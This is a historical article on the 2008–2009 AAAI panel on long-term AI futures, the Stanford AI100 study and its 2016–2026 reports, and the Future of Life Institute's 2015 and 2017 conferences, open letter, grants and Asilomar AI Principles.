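# The AAAI Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and Its Legacy: AI100 and Mainstream AI Safety

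## The 2008–2009 AAAI panel and what it concluded

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures studied how artificial intelligence might affect society in the long run. Twenty-five AI researchers carried out the study in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded in 1979. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) calls the society the oldest in the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then the society's president, commissioned the study and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panellists were sceptical that machines would rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability or that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale, but they asked for more research on both possibilities.

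Later accounts of AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) disagree about how much the panel mattered. Some trace the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University took on in 2014, back to the panel. Others begin with two conferences that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, held in 2015 and 2017. The panel's importance depends largely on what the panellists concluded, which was more mixed than the word "sceptical" suggests.

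### The commission and its two central ideas

Grosz and Stone write that Horvitz had in mind "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI", but the charge that AAAI published was broad. Panellists were to consider what successes AI might have and when, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of such machines. They were also to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research, or policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

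Public anxiety was part of the reason. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had written the book *The Singularity Is Near*, and a film of the same name was on its way. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report from August 2009, mentions that some panellists saw "a perception of urgency by non-experts" around the study.

Two related ideas, the "intelligence explosion" and the "singularity", lay behind the anxiety. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the first in 1965, and MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* briefly summarizes the argument (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on such risks). If people build a machine clever enough to make itself cleverer, the improved machine can find improvements that its earlier version missed, and this can repeat until the machine far surpasses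 human abilities. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, since the process slows down if they get harder faster than the machine gets cleverer. Later writers, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, used "singularity" for much the same event.

Loss of control is different from an intelligence explosion, though people often confuse them. It means people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that writers have imagined it happening both through a fast run-up to a singularity and along "a slow, insidious course of refinement". Rejecting the intelligence explosion therefore does not rule out the slow version.

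### Who took part

The panel drew its members from mainstream AI research. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Vinge and Kurzweil were not members. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) noted that the panel also had nobody from machine ethics, the small field that studies how machines might make moral decisions. Wallach and Allen had just published a book on the subject. The panel is good evidence of what leading AI researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence about the merits of arguments that other people had spent years developing.

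The panellists worked by email and telephone for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. AAAI gives the dates as 21–22 February, but a later AI100 account describes a three-day meeting. The caption to AAAI's group photograph names nineteen attendees. It does not name six of the panel's twenty-five members, including Grosz and Stone.

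The panel had three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the one on disruptive advances, which Horvitz and Selman wrote up under the heading of shorter-term challenges. David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the one on ethical and legal issues. AAAI had asked for the "nature and timing" of advances, but the interim report contains no dates or probabilities from any subgroup.

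### Shorter-term, ethical and legal findings

Tambe's subgroup looked for what Horvitz and Selman call "rough edges", places where AI already affected society or soon would. One was privacy, where the panellists saw promise in AI methods that protect personal information while still letting a service adapt to its user. They also wanted more work on collaboration between people and machines, especially on the moment when control passes from one to the other. They thought machines would need to be able to explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they are for this to work well.

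The same subgroup worried that criminals might one day use malware that learns about its victims over long periods, from many sources of data, and then secretly acts against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which this had happened, but the panellists still recommended research on security, cryptography, user modelling and intrusion detection, "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". They were willing to prepare for this danger before anyone had observed it, yet they treated loss of control more calmly.

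Waltz's subgroup considered machines that make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, such as choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It examined how existing law might assign liability when such a system does something harmful that nobody foresaw, but Horvitz and Selman report no solution. The subgroup also discussed machines that look and act increasingly human. A robot that appears to care for someone but has no feelings raises both psychological and ethical questions. On these questions, the subgroup recommended investing in more research and bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

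### The long-term verdict

McAllester's subgroup reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, which Horvitz and Selman liken to a formal version of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. Its members felt that futurists, novelists and the general public dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems in between.

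On the central question, Horvitz and Selman report "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity", and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panellists' recommendations based on this skepticism have two parts that do not fit together well.

In part, the subgroup wanted to reassure people outside the field. It suggested telling them about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to educate the public about the good AI could do, and to turn attention back to problems researchers could act on soon.

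The panellists also had a "shared sense" that the field needed research into better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing, by proof or systematic checking, that it will stay within certain bounds. Fewer panellists ("some", in the interim report) also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the different forms that such an acceleration might take. Horvitz and Selman expected such technical work to improve understanding of how likely and how dangerous each form was.

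Someone can find every version of a vague idea unlikely and still want it made precise. But a panel that thought "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition, and its likelihood more study, was poorly placed to offer the public much confidence about either. The call for verification had wider support, and it makes sense whether or not one believes in an intelligence explosion.

"Overall" also covered a real disagreement. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to McAllester that July and wrote up the conversation in *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected two milestones. At the first, people would converse easily with computers. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer makes a better version of itself and then repeats the step. McAllester would not name a date, but said that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come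 eventually. The chair of the subgroup that reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion thus regarded one as certain in the end. (Fortnow disagreed, on the ground that human thought goes beyond anything a machine can do.)

The organisers' later summaries include more of this disagreement than the interim report. Grosz's slides for a 2015 conference, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list differences of opinion among AI researchers about disruption and loss of control. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, includes "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" among the findings, along with research guidelines, the containment of AI systems, and the need for machines to learn and represent human values. Both also list possible surprises in machine learning, and Grosz gives deep learning as the example. None of these items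 appears in the interim report. The panellists may have discussed them in 2009, but deep learning had transformed the field by the time Grosz and Horvitz made their slides, and it would have been natural for them to remember best the remarks that had proved correct.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, about five years later, Selman recalled a less divided mood. By this account, the general sentiment was that developments called for careful study but no urgent action. The panellists found the warnings of risk from outside AI too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

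### The comparison with 1975

In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman write that they chose the same site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and partly because of its association with the 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable for the public as the biologists' had been.

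The two co-chairs say "the symbolism stops" there. The biologists had met under pressure because they had only recently learned to modify genes, the work was moving fast, and there had recently been a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. AI faced no such emergency. Its progress had been "relatively graceful", and AI scientists admitted to some disappointment at the pace. Selman's later slides describe the 2009 meeting as modelled on the 1975 one, which is a stronger claim than the co-chairs made at the time.

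The remark about slow progress is the nearest thing in the interim report to an argument for the long-term verdict, though Horvitz and Selman offer it only to explain why the two meetings differed. If decades of effort have brought machines nowhere near human ability, it is reasonable to expect that human-level machines will arrive late. The remark is much weaker evidence against Good's hypothesis, which concerns what happens once machines pass a threshold, because we would expect slow progress below that threshold whether or not the hypothesis is true. It also has little bearing on a gradual loss of control. On the same page, Horvitz and Selman describe faster and sometimes large-scale deployment of AI, growing reliance on automation, and toolkits that were giving developers outside the research community sophisticated methods.

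### Reception, 2009–2012

The panel presented its work before publishing anything, in an hour-long session that Horvitz and Selman moderated on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the speakers as Dietterich, Mitchell, Tambe, Waltz, David Parkes and Edwina Rissland, but not McAllester.

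Ten days later the study reached a far larger audience. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a New York Times article of 25 July, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", and a New Scientist article of 27 July. The Times ran its story on the front page, and Fortnow thought it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". According to The Week's *When robots outsmart us*, the reporter John Markoff wrote that AAAI was considering limits on technology that might "run amok", such as autonomous killing drones or unstoppable viruses. Horvitz and Selman's August interim report proposed no such limits. The headline made the study's members sound worried, but McAllester's subgroup advised calming the public.

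That advice also drew criticism. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, argued that machines much more intelligent than humans would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He was ready to grant that people might keep control of them, but he worried about which people would, and reassurance about control does not address the harms he described. Machines that faithfully serve their owners could still bring mass unemployment, invade privacy and give dictators unbeatable armies. If the rich could buy larger minds than the poor, nobody born poor would ever catch up.

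A reader on an online forum where many people discussed AI risk had a simpler complaint. After discovering the interim report in 2010, the reader could find nothing the panel had published to justify its position. The complaint was fair. Horvitz and Selman record the suggestion that scientists should share "the rationale" for their comfort, but they do not give that rationale, and the only hint of it is the remark about the pace of the field. Another reader wrote to McAllester to ask whether anyone had made progress on sharing it. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but personally would not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades.

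People used the panel's verdict as expert testimony even though the reasons for it had not been published. In June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had long warned of it. According to a commenter's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Hanson cited the AAAI report against alarmism.

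The interim report reappeared under the names of Horvitz and Selman (2012) as a chapter of the scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed by two short commentaries. Itamar Arel's commentary criticized the report, which Arel read as a reflection of the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. Arel warned that a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, perhaps with inspiration from neuroscience, and gave deep learning as an example of a promising line of research. Arel thought it wiser to assume that human-level machines were possible and to start asking how long people could control them, because dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

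Vinge wrote the other, friendly commentary. He agreed with the panellists that explicit AI research was only part of a much larger human undertaking, and he considered better collaboration between people and machines the most important step towards a good outcome. He did not say whether he thought a singularity was unlikely.

According to the abstract of the 2012 chapter, the panel had still not issued its final report, and it seems never to have done so. AAAI's page on the study has the co-chairs' interim report, the slides from the IJCAI session and a link to the Times article, but no later document. AAAI had promised that the panel's report would address the "myths and potential realities" of fears about the long term. The few paragraphs from August 2009 are the closest the panel came to doing that.

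## The view that the panel began a lasting institution: AI100

The panel lasted about a year and never published a final report, but people who credit it with a lasting influence can point to AI100, which still exists. AI100 has published a report on the state of AI every five years since 2016, most recently in November 2026. In *Reflections and Framing* (2014), his memo on the programme's origin and design, Horvitz wrote that it "has its roots in a one-year study on Long-term AI Futures", meaning the AAAI panel. AI100 gives the same history on its website. The panel's questions "proved too large to settle in a single study", so Horvitz proposed a programme lasting a century.

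On this view, the panel matters less for its verdict on the intelligence explosion than for starting a practice in which leading AI researchers meet to consider where their field is heading and what might go wrong. AI100 gave that practice a host institution, a budget and a timetable. The claim is credible, though it rests on accounts by people involved in both projects. Horvitz commissioned the panel, proposed AI100 and wrote the memo, and AI100's website attributes the history to him. Grosz and Stone also discuss the panel in their account of AI100, but they were panellists and later led the programme's first committee and first study.

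### From a one-year panel to a hundred-year study

Horvitz thought that many of the matters the panellists had discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting". In a longer programme, each group of researchers could build on what earlier groups had written, watch how AI was developing and give advice before problems became serious. He does not explain why the programme should last a hundred years rather than thirty. But AAAI had asked the panel about machines that might be decades away, and a one-year study would end before anyone could check its forecasts.

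Horvitz, who founded AI100, wanted the programme to address missed opportunities as well as dangers. Researchers had already built AI systems of proven value for healthcare, education and transport, but hardly anyone was using them, and he argued that the delay was wasting money and causing deaths. He expected such missed opportunities to "continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced" about AI.

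Horvitz settled on a university as "the most stable and nurturing host". A scientific society might have served less well, since the panel's study had depended on the initiative of one AAAI president. Early in 2014 he took the proposal to colleagues at Stanford, and the university accepted it that June after much discussion. Stanford was a leading centre of AI research, but Horvitz also valued its strength in ethics, philosophy, psychology, law, medicine and neuroscience. The 2009 panellists had recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, all of whom Stanford had on one campus.

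AI100 launched in December 2014, with Grosz as the first chair of its governing committee. Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for it, so its founding shows how seriously Horvitz took the work the panel left unfinished, but not that AAAI, or AI researchers in general, wanted a successor. AI100 cannot have been a response to the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, because Stanford had accepted the proposal about seven months earlier.

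### How AI100 works

A Standing Committee with rotating membership governs AI100, and a faculty director at Stanford handles the administration. Every five years the committee recruits a separate Study Panel and may give it terms of reference. The panel works for about a year and then publishes a report with assessments and recommendations. Afterwards the committee takes the findings to organisations that might use them and remains available to discuss them. Horvitz's plan also included a public archive at Stanford for the reports, deliberations and related papers. The programme now belongs to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

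Like the AAAI panel, the Study Panel relies on insiders. Around the time of the second report, Stanford University described AI100 as distinctive in two ways, because the panel's members are "firmly rooted within the field of AI" and because the study is repeated every five years. Membership is broader than in 2009, however, and includes people who study AI's effects on society as well as people who build AI systems. The Standing Committee also draws on sociology, ethics and economics.

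Since the second report, each Study Panel has also answered the same twelve "standing questions", including questions about the prospects for more general AI, the most pressing dangers, and what governments should do. This lets a new panel compare its answers with the old ones and see where its predecessors went wrong, a mechanism the AAAI panel lacked.

The comparison has already led to an uncomfortable admission. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a talk on the third report, says the talk will discuss why "the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go". (The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's language models, and scaling means training such models with more data and computing power.) The admission counts in favour of AI100's method, since a one-off panel would never have had to make it. It also weakens the case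 for relying on insiders, whether in 2021 or in 2009, because people who know a technology well can still misjudge how fast it will improve.

The AI Index, an offshoot that began within AI100 in 2017, publishes data on AI every year, and many more people consult it than AI100 itself. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) mentions policymakers and government agencies around the world among the Index's users.

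### The founding memo on safety and loss of control

Horvitz ended the memo with eighteen topics that AI100 might study. He refers directly to the 2009 study in the entries on law, criminal uses of AI, and safety. In the entry on criminal uses, for example, he extends the panellists' worry about malware that learns about its victims to programs that follow people across several devices and run experiments to improve their own skills. Other topics go well beyond the interim report, such as the effect of automation on jobs, the use of machine learning to secretly sway voters, and whether machines could be conscious.

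Under "Safety and autonomy", Horvitz asks how engineers can specify an autonomous system's safe behaviours and verify that it keeps to them. The panellists had broadly agreed that the field needed this research. The problem is hardest when a machine meets a situation its designers did not foresee, so Horvitz also asks whether machines could recognise when they do not know enough to act and ask people for help.

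He suggests three tools for the work. Engineers can use logical theorem proving to show from a formal description of a system that it will never enter certain states, and program verification to check that the code meets its specification. Under decision theory, a machine should ask for help when the expected loss from acting on a mistaken belief exceeds the loss from interrupting someone. All three tools require somebody to write down what counts as safe or as a loss, which is often the hardest part, and a proof applies to the real system only if its assumptions about the world are true. Horvitz expected advances in these areas to be relevant to the loss of control as well.

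"Loss of control of AI systems" is the longest of the eighteen entries. Horvitz notes that people have worried about it for more than a century, in science as well as in fiction. He asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might come about, what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help, but he does not answer these questions. Five years earlier, the panel had advised reassuring the public. The memo's summary of the panel mentions its optimism about the value of AI but not its scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

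Horvitz then discusses people's fear of the danger, writing that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Studies could reduce these anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible, or by guiding work and policies that make those outcomes less likely.

The remark can be read in two ways. Under Horvitz's rule, a worry deserves study before anyone has shown it to be justified, so AI researchers must examine a danger that many of them dismissed. But both of the results he imagines are reassuring, and he does not mention that a study might find the danger worse than people thought. Elsewhere in the memo he treats the fear itself as the problem, asking what lies behind people's fears of superintelligence and whether anxiety about losing control could slow or even shut down AI research that would benefit humanity. The panellists had wanted both to calm the public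 and to study the risk, and Horvitz built both aims into AI100.

### The reports of 2016, 2021 and 2026

Grosz's committee chose life in 2030 as the theme of the first study and narrowed it to a typical North American city. Other options it considered included a survey of AI's subfields and a close look at a single technology. Stone chaired the seventeen-member Study Panel, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. The report covers eight areas of urban life, including transport, healthcare, education and employment.

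This choice largely determined how the report would treat long-term risk. A study of daily life in a city left out military AI and mostly left out machines with general intelligence. Grosz and Stone explain that the report focuses on "specialized AI technologies", which are tailored to particular applications, because these were already spreading through everyday life, while general intelligence was "much further from realization". They hoped the report would start conversations about how society might shape and share AI.

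Stone's panel found no reason to think that AI posed an imminent threat to humanity. The panellists wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. They considered the frightening machines of films and novels fictional, and said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Here they went further than the 2009 panel, which had called the radical outcomes unlikely but not impossible.

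Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the second Study Panel, which published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021 and was the first to answer the standing questions. The panel thought the field was still far from fully general AI, but its answer on the most pressing dangers marked a change from 2016. It wrote that losing meaningful control of AI systems becomes more worrying as they grow more capable and society builds them into its infrastructure. It also mentioned research on machines that depend less on explicit objectives, because designers can easily specify an objective wrongly, and a machine that competently pursues the wrong one can do great harm.

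The panellists then turned to dangers they considered more immediate, such as disinformation, discrimination in medicine, and excessive faith in technology as a cure for social problems. The report also drew on two workshops, one about predictions that public bodies use in high-stakes decisions and the other about machines that provide physical and emotional care. Both subjects closely match the concerns of the AAAI panel's ethical and legal subgroup, and neither workshop dealt with loss of control.

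The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included the AI researchers Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel answered the twelve questions again and added two longer studies of particular subjects. The report covers scientific discovery, investment, energy use, warfare, deepfakes and international governance.

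In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. The tenth is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need more attention than ever. Ten years earlier, Stone's panel had dismissed such risks with the same comparison to fiction.

The tenth conclusion does not specify which risks it covers. Loss of control is the obvious candidate, since earlier writers had often linked it to science fiction, but the phrase could also cover other dangers. The sixth conclusion is more specific. In it, Wooldridge's panel describes cybersecurity as a major area of risk for the abuse of AI, and also as one where "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". These harms may not require a person with bad intentions, as abuse does. Constantin reports the panel's finding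 that AI systems have already discovered serious security flaws in code, which shows that the necessary skill exists, but not that an AI system would use it against its operators' wishes.

The panel's last conclusion is that few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026, and that the next five years should surprise everyone as much if the pace continues. "This report will be out of date by the time you read it", the panellists wrote. In 2009 the field's slow pace had disappointed some researchers.

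Eight days after publication, the Financial Times ran an article about the dangers of "handoverism". According to Stanford HAI's summary, the report argues that deploying AI is a collective choice rather than a technological inevitability, so society has to stay in the loop. Its concern is that even if no machine escapes its makers, people can lose control by giving it away through a series of convenient decisions. This is close to the slow route that Horvitz described in 2014.

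### A survey of social effects or a safety programme?

An obvious objection to the case for descent is that AI100 surveys the social effects of AI and does not work on making AI safe. The space each report gives to loss of control largely supports this objection. The 2016 report, which was about city life, gave the subject a few dismissive sentences. The 2021 report gave it a short passage in one of twelve answers. Even in the 2026 report, only one of twelve conclusions mentions risks familiar from science fiction, and the same sentence also covers existing ethical concerns. Horvitz had given loss of control the longest entry in the memo, but neither of the first two reports gave it comparable prominence.

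Defenders of AI100 could reply that safety includes more than loss of control. Horvitz's topics for AI100 included keeping medical systems reliable, securing networks against AI-assisted attacks and managing how a machine hands control back to a person, which are all safety problems too. This reply is fair, but it makes AI100 a successor to the AAAI panel's shorter-term and legal subgroups much more than to the one that studied loss of control.

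A better defence is that AI100 keeps a record of what established researchers believe. If an organisation founded to study existential risk reports that the risk is growing, sceptics can reply that it was bound to say so. They cannot say this so easily of a Study Panel that Stanford recruits from across the field to assess AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The change between the 2016 and 2026 reports is therefore some evidence of how mainstream opinion changed, although the two panels had different members and answered different questions. But nothing in the three reports shows that AI100 caused the change, and AI's rapid progress over the same decade is a simpler explanation.

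Horvitz's design also did not include a laboratory or research grants. A Study Panel can recommend work on verification, or on machines that ask for help when they need it, but others have to fund that work and carry it out.

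## The view that mainstream AI safety began with the conferences of 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began funding AI safety research in 2015. It was about a year old, relied entirely on volunteers and did not belong to any of AI's scientific societies. None of its founders was an established AI researcher. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre were physicists, Jaan Tallinn had been an engineer at Skype, Viktoriya Krakovna was finishing a doctorate in statistics, and Meia Chita-Tegmark worked in psychology.

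The case for starting the history of mainstream AI safety with FLI rests on the results of its two conferences. After the first, thousands of people signed a public letter and 37 research teams received funding. After the second, well-known AI researchers signed principles that mention superintelligence. The AAAI panel had also recommended research but had no money to fund it.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

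The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research that could "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge supported the conference.

About 80 people came, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Economists and lawyers attended too. So did people who had spent years warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014. Vinge, Wallach and Hibbard, who had all commented on the 2009 panel from outside, now took part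 alongside the people building the technology.

FLI kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It did not publicly announce the conference until it was over. The organisers wanted candid discussion, and the press coverage of the 2009 panel gave them reason to worry about publicity.

The programme had four themes: economics, the path to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. In the third session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave talks, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the discussion afterwards. FLI asked what the likely outcomes would be if an intelligence explosion happened, and what people could do now to make a good outcome more probable. Because these questions were conditional, a sceptic could work on them without conceding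 that an explosion was likely, whereas the AAAI panel's best-known finding was about that likelihood.

### The open letter

By the end of the conference, nearly all the participants had signed an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January. AAAI's magazine reprinted the text that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by which time nearly 7,000 people had signed. The total later passed 11,000.

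Who the early signatories were mattered more than how many people signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, as well as Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and research leaders from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were on the same list.

The letter they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very mild. The signatories agree that AI is making steady progress, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should work on making it "robust and beneficial". They summarise the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control". People worried only about self-driving cars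 could sign it alongside people who expected an intelligence explosion.

In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), staff at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, say they do not know how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. They argue that either answer is a reason for concern. If the signatories did mean to support it, then experts take the problem seriously. If they did not, they still signed without adding a disclaimer, which suggests that the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it.

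That may be a good argument for a philanthropist deciding what to fund. It is much weaker as evidence about the history of the field, because only the first answer would show that mainstream researchers had changed their minds about loss of control. The letter does show that by January 2015 a leading AI researcher could sign a public call for safety research alongside Yudkowsky with little damage to their reputation.

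### Musk's money and the first grants

Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, a donation that CSER (2015) announced on 15 January. By FLI's account, the researchers' agreement persuaded him. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, adding that he agreed with them.

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a share. On 1 July FLI chose 37 projects to receive about $7 million in total (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk contributed at most $6 million of this, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than the $6 million could cover. In 2018 FLI gave out another $2 million of Musk's money in ten grants (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General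 Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). The two rounds therefore used at most about $8 million of his $10 million.

Three of the 2015 teams worked on ways for a machine to learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI studied how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems in line with human values, while other grantees studied autonomous weapons or the effects of AI on the economy. Dietterich's project was about what he called "unknown unknowns". AI researchers had long used probabilities to handle uncertainty about possibilities they had listed in advance. Dietterich wanted a learning system to detect when it had met something its designers had not listed, and then to act cautiously.

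Open Philanthropy considered this the first grant competition explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on the risks of advanced AI. That is probably the best single piece of evidence for dating the field from 2015. A professor curious about the subject in 2010 could have read the AAAI panel's recommendations, but would have had trouble paying a student to act on them. Krakovna later said that the first round supported more than 40 papers.

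FLI told the competition's finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason and might also help explain why the winning projects included relatively little work on deep learning. This gap was unfortunate because deep learning later produced the systems that AI safety researchers now worry about most.

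### FLI's account of its own role

At the end of 2015, FLI took a good deal of credit for bringing AI safety into the mainstream. Conn (2015), in *2015*, wrote that "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety" before the Puerto Rico conference. She cited a Washington Post article by Joel Achenbach, published four days before the year ended, as arguing that 2015 was when the "beneficial AI movement went mainstream", and wrote that FLI was excited and grateful "to have helped make this happen".

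GiveWell broadly agreed about the starting point, writing that mainstream computer scientists had given the risks only limited attention before the letter. Its staff had attended the conference and its sister organisation had helped pay for the grants, so it was not a disinterested observer. But it had some basis for the judgement, because it had been looking into the subject informally for several years and had tried to find out why more computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments.

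FLI's claim is weaker on what caused the change. FLI probably helped, but there were other causes. Bostrom's book was already out, Hawking and Musk had been warning the public since 2014, and AI was improving quickly. The letter cites "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification and other tasks. A similar conference in 2010 would probably have attracted fewer company founders and much less money.

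### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held its second large conference at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017. The grant winners met there first, for a two-day workshop on their results. FLI's *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists roughly 150 attendees, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI (Amodei now runs Anthropic), as well as LeCun, Bengio and Kurzweil. As in Puerto Rico, FLI released talks only with the speaker's approval.

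The main product was a list of 23 principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at it:

1. They read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled the opinions they found there, and condensed them into a draft.
2. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily.
3. Small groups discussed the principles at Asilomar, proposing new ones and sometimes several competing versions of the same one.
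4. All the attendees then said which versions they supported, and FLI kept only those with the support of at least 90% of participants.

A threshold of 90% guarantees wide agreement, but it also favours wording that almost nobody could object to. Many of the principles are this uncontroversial, such as that AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". The last five, which FLI groups as "longer-term issues", are more surprising.

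The principle on capability caution in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that, because there is no consensus among experts, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Under another principle, people should plan for and mitigate catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", according to the principle on recursive self-improvement. The final principle is that people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

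None of this strictly contradicts the AAAI panel, since a person can doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and still want tight controls on any machine that might start one. But researchers drew a different practical conclusion from their uncertainty. In 2009 McAllester's subgroup wanted to reassure the public, while in 2017 the participants treated the lack of consensus as a reason to prepare.

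Some of those who signed were not worried. Dan Weld, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle on capability caution because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he disliked its implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and thought that unemployment and terrorists' use of AI were much more pressing. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, because they lose little if it never happens.

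The principles eventually gathered 5,720 signatures. When there were about 3,500, a third came from researchers in AI and robotics. Bengio, LeCun and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed, as did Hawking and Musk. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records a California resolution supporting all 23 principles.

### How the meetings differed from the panel

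| | AAAI panel, 2008–2009 | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | AAAI's president | FLI, with a committee mostly of AI researchers | FLI, with a similar committee |
| Participants | 25 AI researchers | About 80 people from AI, business, economics, law and existential-risk research | About 150 people from a similar range of fields |
| Main publications | An interim report | An open letter and a list of research priorities | 23 principles, and videos of most talks |
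| Research money | None to award | About $7 million in 2015 | No new fund; $2 million more from Musk's gift in 2018 |

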